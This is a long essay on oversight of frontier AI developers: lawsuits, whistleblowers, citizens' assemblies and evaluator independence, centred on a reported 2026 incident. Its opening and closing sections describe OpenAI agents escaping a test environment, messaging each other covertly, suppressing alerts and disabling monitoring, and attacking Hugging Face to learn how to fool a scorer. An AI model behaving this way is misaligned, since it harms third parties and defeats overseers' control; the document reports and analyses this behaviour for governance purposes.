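State governments can demand information from AI companies. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face that month. The company published reports and let outside investigators examine its records, but several states wanted more. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena, a legal order to provide information, in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California served its own subpoena in October.

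On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He argues that this broke the state's unfair competition law and was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

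No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had been open about the attack, had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general. The first part of his reply may well be true, but it does not show whether OpenAI's own precautions were good enough.

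The most informative new fact seems to come from OpenAI itself. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company told Bonta's office it lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. Companies rarely exaggerate facts that make them look bad, so this number deserves more belief than the state's description of OpenAI's culture. But AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which readers could easily take to mean 80 hacked organisations. IBTimes UK warns that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

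The state also relied on what OpenAI had published. Bonta cited its October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that sees its own disclosures quoted in a lawsuit may publish less next time. Subpoenas make this less attractive, because the state can ask for the information anyway and silence may look worse in court.

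The case could reveal much more if it reaches the stage where the two sides exchange evidence. Bonta says nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI has not been transparent, and he will have to support that claim with documents and witnesses. But a judge can seal sensitive material, and the parties can settle before a trial. The public may then learn that OpenAI changed its practices without learning what happened in the other incidents.

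The fines alone would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities as defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the fines would total $400,000. The state could count violations differently. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it works.

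### Parliament and the press

Legislatures can also question companies and officials in public. The California complaint includes an allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026. In October, an Australian parliamentary hearing dealt with the breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. At a hearing like this, legislators can compare the company's account with the government's, because the government runs the affected system and has its own records of who used it. They can ask when the company noticed, when it told the government, and whether the government had noticed first.

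A lawsuit is limited to its legal claims, but a member of parliament can ask about anything that worries voters, including who should have been told and what the law ought to require. The questioning may be less thorough than in a lawsuit, because members have limited time, few are specialists, and some may prefer a memorable exchange to a careful one. They also need technical advice to recognise an incomplete answer.

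Journalists cannot force anyone to answer, but they can learn enough from other sources to ask a company specific questions. Google confirmed an incident after a report in the Wall Street Journal. The same newspaper broke the news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). When a company confirms a story, readers no longer depend on an anonymous source for the basic fact. But the company can confirm that something happened without explaining the cause or how serious it was.

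The press matters here partly because the public may not see official reports. Under SB 53, California developers report serious incidents to a state office, which helps the state but does not by itself inform anyone else. A reporter usually needs a source inside the company to learn about an incident it has not announced.

### Employees who talk to outsiders

Employees know which incidents never appeared in a report and whether managers ignored a warning, but they are easy to punish. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the power to address the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.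 But SB 53 does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the people employees can safely tell.

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). They went public on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

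Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his account that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

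Balesni said OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any and said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said employees would now conclude that they could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones.

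OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that an investigation had uncovered a serious breach of trust beyond anything in their letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the company's statement in full. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it encouraged internal criticism. It agreed with the researchers that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor its models. It did not say what information they had mishandled, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private.

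The published evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI may have found a real violation that it has good reasons not to describe. The researchers may also be right that it used the rules as a pretext, which a company can do even when someone has broken a rule. To judge, an independent person would need to see the policy, the material the researchers shared, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did something similar. Balesni invited the company to write to the three of them with specific concerns. If they sued, a court could require OpenAI to produce the records.

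Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. This fear has not come true so far. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that in November OpenAI named METR among four outside evaluators that would get access to its internal systems. The agreement does not settle why OpenAI dismissed Korbak. Employees may still be more cautious about what they tell METR's staff, and access to documents is less useful to an evaluator if nobody dares to point out which ones matter.

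What employees say is also hard to publish. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI, which let Apollo publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. This protects OpenAI from unsupported rumours, but if an employee is the only witness to something, Apollo can't report it without OpenAI's confirmation. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

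OpenAI has had such disputes before. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024, when it was again unclear what they had supposedly leaked. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that year, said he had given up shares in the company to stay free to criticise it. Few employees can afford to do that, so the public will mostly hear from people who are unusually worried, angry or rich.

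### Whether arguing rewards accuracy

Lawyers try to win, and they can do it by leaving out inconvenient facts or making good evidence look doubtful. A company can hire more experts than its critics can and drag out a dispute until the critics run out of money. Critics have their own incentives to exaggerate. Bonta's remark about 80 incidents was not false, but it could lead people to imagine something worse than the complaint describes. A science court would have faced the same difficulty, since a persuasive advocate might win with the weaker case.

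Defenders of open dispute can reply that advocates already shape this debate through launch posts and press releases, where nobody can interrupt them. In an open dispute, an opponent can at least point out what they left out. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* tested a version of this argument by comparing people who heard two AI advisers argue opposite sides of a disputed factual claim with people who heard only one adviser.

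*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) reports that hearing both sides helped people judge the claims. But the researchers in such an experiment already know the right answer, and the two advisers are about equally skilled, whereas a developer and its critics are seldom so evenly matched.

Adversarial collaboration deals with the problem more directly by making opponents agree on a test before anyone knows the result. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the views of 29 scholars, mostly in psychology and economics, who had worked on 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary collaboration because they had to justify every choice of method to someone who disagreed. But they thought the results were better, and serious quarrels were rare.

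Hardly anyone abandoned their original theory. One participant said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". But one team discovered that its own choice of analysis had partly caused a result that seemed to contradict the existing model. An opponent is well placed to find this kind of error, and correcting it improves the evidence even if the two sides still disagree about the theory.

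The survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. The participants were also rating their own work, and Tetlock, who co-wrote the survey, is a prominent supporter of the method. He also worked on the Forecasting Research Institute's project, in which careful and mostly friendly argument barely changed either side's views.

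Developers and their critics could still adopt the rule of agreeing on a test in advance. Before METR tested Sol, for example, OpenAI and a sceptical outsider could have agreed in writing on what counted as cheating and how to score it. METR would still have had too few long tasks for a precise estimate, but neither side could have chosen its preferred figure after seeing all three.

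## The case for citizen deliberation

Even if OpenAI and its critics agreed on a test for Sol and accepted the result, they would still have to decide whether the company should release the model. Two people can agree that a model has a one in a thousand chance of helping someone start an epidemic and still disagree about releasing it, because one hopes it will speed up research on her illness and the other expects no benefit. Supporters of citizen deliberation conclude that the people who would bear a risk should decide how much of it to accept, after hearing the evidence.

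Developers make most of these choices today. OpenAI wrote the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its models fall below them. According to DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, public deliberation is needed to decide which of the options that experts identify as possible are desirable.

A small group of citizens can spend several weekends on one subject and question people who disagree about it. Most of them don't work in AI, so their careers don't depend on a developer's goodwill. Opinion polls are a poor substitute because most respondents have spent only a few seconds on the question. Elections are no better, because voters have to weigh AI along with taxes, schools and other issues.

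Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four jobs, not all of which suit citizens. Citizens are well placed to say how much risk a society should run and for what purpose, and to judge afterwards whether an institution behaved acceptably. Diagnosing a technical failure suits them poorly because it takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes dangerous information. In an emergency officials have to act quickly, but citizens can set limits in advance on what officials may do. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, a citizens' assembly could have said beforehand when a company must shut down a test, and later whether OpenAI had acted soon enough, but it could not have worked out what the agents did.

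### Coffee houses and the people outside them

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known account of how ordinary people came to judge public affairs by argument in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962). He described a new kind of public that formed in eighteenth-century Europe, first in Britain. Merchants, writers, lawyers and some aristocrats met in coffee houses and argued about books, trade and eventually the government. Habermas thought London had about 3,000 coffee houses by 1710. Journals spread these arguments between coffee houses. One journal, the *Guardian* of 1713, printed some of the letters that readers put into the mouth of a carved lion's head at Button's coffee house.

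Habermas thought these gatherings had three things in common. People set rank aside, so that a good argument counted no matter who made it. They discussed matters that church and state had previously interpreted for them. And in principle anyone who could read and pay for coffee could join in. Together the gatherings formed what he called the public sphere, where private people discussed common affairs and required those in power to give reasons.

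He believed it declined from the later nineteenth century. Newspapers came to depend on advertising and a mass readership, and people consumed opinions at home instead of arguing about them with others. Large firms, parties and government departments bargained with one another, then hired public relations staff to win approval for the result. "Publicity" had once meant exposing those in power to questions, but it came to mean putting on a display. A launch post that announces a model's safety scores to people who have no way to question them is publicity in this later sense.

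The American philosopher Nancy Fraser objected in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990) that the coffee-house public had excluded women and most working men. Letting them in would not have been enough, she argued, because differences in status persist even when people agree to ignore them. Educated men still set the tone, interrupt more, and decide which remarks count as sensible and which matters count as public. Most people treated domestic violence as a private matter until feminists, who had built up their own journals, bookshops and meetings, forced it into general debate.

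Fraser also distinguished weak publics, which only form opinions, from strong publics such as parliaments, which also make decisions. People in power can listen to a weak public and then do what they had already planned. Her two objections suggest asking, of any deliberation about AI, who gets to take part and whether what they say affects any decisions.

### Lippmann's doubt and Dewey's reply

Even a perfectly inclusive public might not be able to judge something like Sol's time horizon. The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the general argument in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925). Most people, he wrote, know public affairs only through simplified pictures in their heads, built from news reports and stereotypes. They have jobs and families and cannot study every question on which a democracy supposedly wants their opinion. Lippmann wanted independent experts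 to collect the facts for officials. The public would step in occasionally, when those in charge were failing, and back whichever side seemed to be acting openly and by the rules.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this description but not the remedy. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he compared citizens to people who wear shoes: only the wearer can say where a shoe pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He argued that experts who lose touch with the people they serve will develop interests of their own and won't know which problems need solving. Citizens needed to be able to judge what other people's findings meant for their common life, but they did not have to do the research themselves. Dewey thought better conditions for debate would help them make these judgments.

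Dewey's argument that citizens know something experts don't is stronger for some AI risks than for others. A nurse whose hospital uses an AI system knows things about its failures that the developer doesn't. But nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so ordinary experience gives citizens little extra information about that risk. They would still have a right to a say in whether to run it.

Dewey also said little about which institutions could improve debate. Deliberative democrats have since proposed one in which a few citizens, chosen by lot, study a single question properly. This partly meets Lippmann's objection about time, because everyone else can get on with their lives. Whether non-experts can tell which expert to believe is a separate problem with its own body of research.

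### How a mini-public works

Such a group is called a mini-public. Citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and consensus conferences are all examples, and DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* reports that more than 1,000 have been held worldwide.

The organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen households, and most people ignore the letter. Those who reply tend to be older and better educated than average, so the organisers select members from them in a second draw with quotas, a method called stratification. If 60% of the volunteers have a degree in a country where 30% of adults do, the organisers fill only 30% of the places with graduates. They set similar quotas for age, sex, region and sometimes opinions on the subject. Paying members and covering childcare bring in people who could not otherwise come. But quotas cannot correct for traits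 that nobody measured, such as whether someone enjoys long meetings.

The next step is the briefing, which *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) describes as an educational phase that introduces members to the issue. Members read prepared material, ideally checked by people on opposing sides. They then question experts who disagree with one another, and in the better designs they can ask for witnesses the organisers did not think of. Between sessions, they talk in groups of about eight, where a facilitator tries to stop confident speakers from taking over, which was one of Fraser's worries. Finally, the groups draft recommendations, and the whole assembly amends them and votes. Some assemblies also publish minority views.

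In a deliberative poll, a form developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, participants fill in the same questionnaire before and after they deliberate, and do no drafting. The organisers compare the answers, often with those of a control group that did not take part, to see how opinions change when people learn more. The format also reduces the pressure to agree, but participants can choose only among the answers on the questionnaire.

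Both forms show what a cross-section of citizens concluded after studying a matter, and that conclusion is worth knowing only if they studied it under fair conditions. Neither form measures what the country currently thinks. Even a perfect random sample of 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way on a yes-or-no question, and by the end the members know far more than the people they represent.

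### Three precedents

The closest precedent for citizen deliberation about AI risk comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms and grows them in bacteria. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause a new disease. The city council asked for a pause in the riskier experiments, and the city manager appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. The board spent about 100 hours on its review and heard from scientists on both sides. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead, with precautions stricter than the federal guidelines. The council made the recommendations law the following month.

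An official picked the board's members, so it was not a true mini-public. But the harm it considered was unlikely, possibly severe and new to science, and experts disagreed about it. The members neither panicked nor simply deferred to Harvard. The contested experiments were on hold while they worked, which gave the university a reason to answer their questions.

In Denmark, a technology board set up by parliament began holding consensus conferences in 1987. About 15 lay people spent two weekends preparing and wrote their own questions for experts. They then questioned the experts in public for several days and drafted a report, in which the experts could correct only factual errors. After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and farming, parliament excluded research on genetically modified animals from a funding programme. In 1989 a panel opposed the general use of radiation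 to preserve food, and parliament allowed it only for dried spices.

In 2003 Britain tried something much larger, a government-funded debate called "GM Nation?" on whether to grow genetically modified crops commercially. An independent board ran the debate, which included more than 600 local meetings open to anyone, and some 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half said they never wanted to see GM crops grown. Because people who attend such meetings usually have strong views already, the board also recruited 77 others who had not been involved in the issue. This group met twice, two weeks apart, and looked into the issue between meetings. They became more willing to accept some benefits, such as medical ones, but also more worried about the risks. Overall, the debate showed little public support for growing the crops soon and widespread distrust of both government and biotechnology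 companies.

In March 2004 the government agreed in principle to one variety of GM maize, with conditions, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape that it had tested. It relied mainly on field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife. Opponents could say that it had ignored the public, while ministers could say that the loudest participants had never represented the public. The 77 recruits were the best answer to the ministers' argument, but there were too few of them to be very persuasive.

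### What citizens have said about AI

Organisers have since applied versions of these methods to questions about AI. The exercises below differ greatly in size, and most dealt with AI in daily life.

| Deliberation | Date | Members | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford and Meta forum | October 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Online deliberative poll | How chatbots should behave |
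| UK People's Panel on AI | Autumn 2023 | 11 | A week at events around the Bletchley summit | What governments and companies should do about AI |
| Belgian citizens' panel | February to April 2024 | 60 | Three weekends in Brussels | How AI should develop in the EU |
| Stanford poll on Colorado's AI law | October 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 from Colorado | Deliberative poll with control groups | Rules for algorithms that make decisions |
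| Industry-wide forum | November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States | Community forum run with Stanford | How people should use AI agents |
| Assembly in French-speaking Switzerland | November 2025 | 40 | Citizens' assembly, alongside a survey of 734 people | AI in general |
| European Citizens' Panel | Ended after November 2025 | About 150 from 27 countries | Three sessions over three months | Democratic resilience |

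The UK panel was the smallest but the closest to the debate on AI safety. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, brought its members to the public events held around the government's summit to listen to the speakers and question some of them. The panel called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens taking part as well as governments and experts, and for more public say in Britain's own rules. A panel of eleven people can show that outsiders are able to follow the discussion, but it is too small to show what the British public would think.

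The Belgian panel produced nine messages, on subjects from jobs and schools to deepfakes and energy use. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) prints them in full. The members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and wanted people to keep enough basic skills to take over when a system fails. They worried that a few mostly non-European companies held too much power and knowledge, and named OpenAI as one of them. They also complained that citizens were told little about how AI was developing, and were surprised that the Belgian media took so little interest in their work.

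The Swiss assembly agreed on 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the American poll on Colorado's law. Citizens discussed rules for software that makes decisions about people, and the organisers left out generative AI. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law. Deliberation takes months to arrange, so the question may have changed by the time the members report.

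Stanford's first forum on generative AI with Meta was the largest of these exercises. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities in each country accepted chatbots that draw on a user's past conversations, or that seem human, provided the company tells users. This finding is useful to chatbot designers, though few people would have expected the public to oppose telling users.

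The Brussels Times reported that the latest panel discussed AI along with political transparency, social media, inequality and crisis preparedness, and handed 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission. On technology, the members wanted people to benefit from new tools with the risks properly managed, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*. Hardly anyone would disagree with that aim, but it does not help an official decide which risks to accept.

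### Almost nobody has asked about catastrophe

None of these seven exercises made catastrophic risk its main question, even though supporters of lay judgement have their strongest argument there. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is closer to that subject. It surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, before and after the event, about how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how sure they were, and how much priority the world should give to preventing one. But these people had chosen to attend, and they did not have to work out a recommendation together. The survey can therefore show whether a talk changes its audience's minds, but not what risk a cross-section of citizens would accept.

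One reason for the gap may be what *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) calls "existential fatigue", the tendency to disengage when a danger seems remote and overwhelming. This may explain why the public rarely discusses the subject without prompting, but fatigue should matter less in a mini-public, which pays its members to attend and gives them time to consider the subject. The organisers' motives are probably a better explanation. A government or company that commissions a panel usually wants advice it can use, and "stop" or "wait two years" is harder to use than a request for clear labels.

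In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed an assembly on this subject. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation taken from Rousseau. If every hunter stays at his post, they catch a stag and all eat well. If one leaves to chase a hare, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will chase the hare if he expects somebody else to. Landemore and Tang argue that AI companies and governments would likewise all do better by slowing down together, but that each fears a rival will race ahead.

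Landemore and Tang think the parties to an agreement on the pace of AI development need assurance more than force. Someone all sides find credible has to verify that everyone is keeping to the agreed pace. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by developers, working to thresholds that developers set, could reassure a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments.

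Such an assembly seems better suited to choosing a pace for AI development than to reassuring anyone. Its members could not inspect a data centre in China or read OpenAI's training records, so they would depend on the evaluators whom rivals may not trust. The comparison also holds only if every side prefers a shared slowdown to winning. A government that would rather have the lead has a reason to keep racing even when it trusts the others. Unlike evaluators, an assembly could still say how fast is too fast on behalf of people with no financial stake in the result.

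### Who writes the briefing

Any assembly on the pace of AI would have to rely on whoever framed the question and chose the speakers. The political scientists Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart saw this happen in the Belgian panel and in a panel of 150 citizens that the European Commission held on virtual worlds in 2023. They attended every session of both and report on them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026). "Citizenwashing" means using citizens to make a policy look as though the public had shaped it.

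The Commission asked its panel what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", so nobody asked members whether Europe should invest in virtual worlds at all. Speakers came mostly from the Commission, then from universities and companies. The organisers played a promotional film by the carmaker Renault without offering a critical view. At the end of the first weekend, experts answered members' questions about the technology while an improvised comedy troupe gave joke answers to the same questions. In the last working session, one member was still asking what the metaverse was.

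In Belgium the members heard from more than 40 experts, mainly researchers, consultants and people from business, but not from trade unions or digital rights groups. A moderator cut off a member who asked why speakers on defence kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza. The organisers also changed the speakers for the final session because they were concerned that members had been so critical of AI early on.

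Changing the speakers can be fair if the first ones were one-sided. But Petit and Oleart say the early speakers were mostly positive about AI and none attacked it outright, so the members reached their doubts largely by themselves. This is the most damaging detail in the study, because it suggests that the organisers had an outcome in mind.

The panel's published messages only partly support this charge. Petit and Oleart describe the economic proposals as mostly calls for private investment, low taxes and public-private partnerships. But the members also wrote that AI monopolies could be "a danger to democracy", asked whether Europe's economic model was still viable, and raised the idea of a robot tax. Technology companies are unlikely to have chosen these messages. The study is also an interpretation by two observers who, as they acknowledge, could follow only the French-speaking small groups.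 It gives good evidence that the organisers narrowed the discussion, but weaker evidence that they decided its outcome.

A panel is harder to steer if it writes its own questions, as panels in Denmark do. Organisers can also let opponents of a technology approve the briefing and nominate some of the witnesses. An oversight committee does not guarantee that a panel won't be steered, since the Belgian panel had one. Even a scrupulous organiser, like the UN's expert panel, can only work from what developers and evaluators have disclosed.

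Better briefing would not answer the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that when a mini-public decides, everyone else has to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose. Petit and Oleart quote her remark that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". Someone who already has to trust METR about Sol would then have to trust a panel of strangers as well. Lafont does see a use for mini-publics that start a wider public debate instead of ending it. That role suits an assembly on AI risk, provided it publishes its evidence and reasons and gets more newspaper coverage than Belgium's did.

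### Forums that companies pay for

This suspicion is stronger when companies organise deliberation about their own products. Democracy Technologies, a news site, called Meta's partnership with Stanford the first time a private company had initiated a deliberative poll on matters relevant to its products. Stanford's staff ran the process, which gave some protection against rigged questions or selective reporting. The industry-wide forum of 2025 went further by involving several firms. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

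Kris Rose, who worked on Meta's forums and is now at IBM, defends the approach in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026). He thinks the public should set values and priorities and leave experts to put them into practice. He argues that companies have a commercial reason to listen, because they will lose their customers' trust if they ignore public anxiety. Siu, from the Stanford lab that runs the forums, argues in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025) that a few people behind closed doors otherwise write the rules for how AI behaves. Compared with that, a forum is an improvement even if the company keeps the final say.

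The questions the companies asked show the limits of their forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. A company can act on the answers without giving up anything important. The forum did not ask its 503 participants whether firms should release agents that sometimes escape their makers' control, or who should be able to stop them.

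Landemore recalls in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. The resulting model was less biased in some respects than the standard one. But a small team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution for Claude published in January 2026, with help from Claude and a few outside experts. OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to try out ways of collecting public views. Landemore advised that programme and says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could have supported.

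This record supports the charge that companies have consulted the public without giving up power, though it does not show that they intended to deceive anyone. The Anthropic experiment changed a real model, which is more than most panels achieve, but the company remained free to write the next version without consulting the public.

Landemore nevertheless wants the companies to go first on a much larger scale. Chatbots would interview people all over the world about what AI should and should never do, and models would draft a statement from the answers within months. People would then debate it online, and national assemblies and a global one could later amend or replace it. She argues that only AI companies can reach a billion people quickly enough. She admits that the draft would have limited legitimacy, and cites an *Economist* investigation that found that 25 leading models often held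 more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries. A company's model would also summarise complaints about that company. Letting outsiders check the summaries against the original answers would help, but the interviews would contain private information that many people would not want published.

Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with Connected by Data as its interim secretariat, is trying an approach that does not depend on the companies. It wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. Governments would then convene the assemblies, as they did in Belgium and at the European Commission, so the campaign will face the problems that Petit and Oleart described unless someone else controls the agenda.

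A company that wanted to be believed could copy the arrangement in Cambridge. It could let an independent body choose the question and the witnesses, promise beforehand to publish the recommendations in full, and delay the disputed release until the citizens had reported. Because the delay would cost money, outsiders could take it as a sign that the company meant to listen.

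## Can an evaluator be independent when the company controls access?

Expert panels and citizens' assemblies depend on people who have seen a developer's records, and the developer usually decides who those people are, what they may look at and how much they may publish. Some people who work on AI safety think limited visits are still worthwhile because each one makes it easier to ask for more access. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommended that developers start hosting evaluators at once and treat this as a first step. Others think a limited visit makes a company look more thoroughly examined than it has been.

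Both views depend on how much an examiner's judgement suffers when the examiner needs the company's goodwill. Economists have measured this in another industry.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire a private auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. The factory traditionally chose and paid the auditor, so an honest auditor could lose the work to a more lenient one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

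The researchers divided 473 factories into two groups at random and followed them for two years. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting factories choose them, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent engineers repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned more if their readings were accurate.

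Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had invented them. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from picking better auditors.

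Factories with the new auditors also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The trial changed several things together, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. It also concerned a simple measurement that a second engineer could repeat the same week. Few findings about an AI model are so easy to repeat, so leniency in an AI evaluator is harder to detect. But AI evaluators publish reports under their own names and care about their reputation among other researchers, whereas Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that had rarely checked their work.

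### Arthur Andersen's desks at Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron and did not want to upset a valuable client. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

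Enron's auditor, Andersen, had staff working permanently at Enron's Houston headquarters and a right to see the accounts. But when Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on accounting standards, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen stopped him from advising on the audit. An evaluator working inside an AI company could fail in the same way if the company can influence who is assigned to the work.

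METR takes no payment from developers, so the main concern about its independence is access. It needs permission from OpenAI or Anthropic each time it wants to study one of their unreleased models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists each assessment as either a partnership or work with no company involvement. The three from 2025 with no company involvement all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

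### Six days at OpenAI

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let three investigators into its San Francisco offices: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work. The investigators and OpenAI agreed beforehand on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but it invited the investigators back twice in August, for a total of six days.

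They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had discovered a way to leave messages for one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

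If OpenAI had kept to two days, METR would have published a less accurate report, perhaps without realising it. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, it gave them 1,196 transcripts covering almost every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators learned only on the last visit that a name they had taken for a project phase belonged to an agent that organised much of the work.

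OpenAI chose to invite the investigators back and gave them the better data, which supporters of negotiated access can cite in its favor. Critics can reply that the report's accuracy depended on OpenAI's choice.

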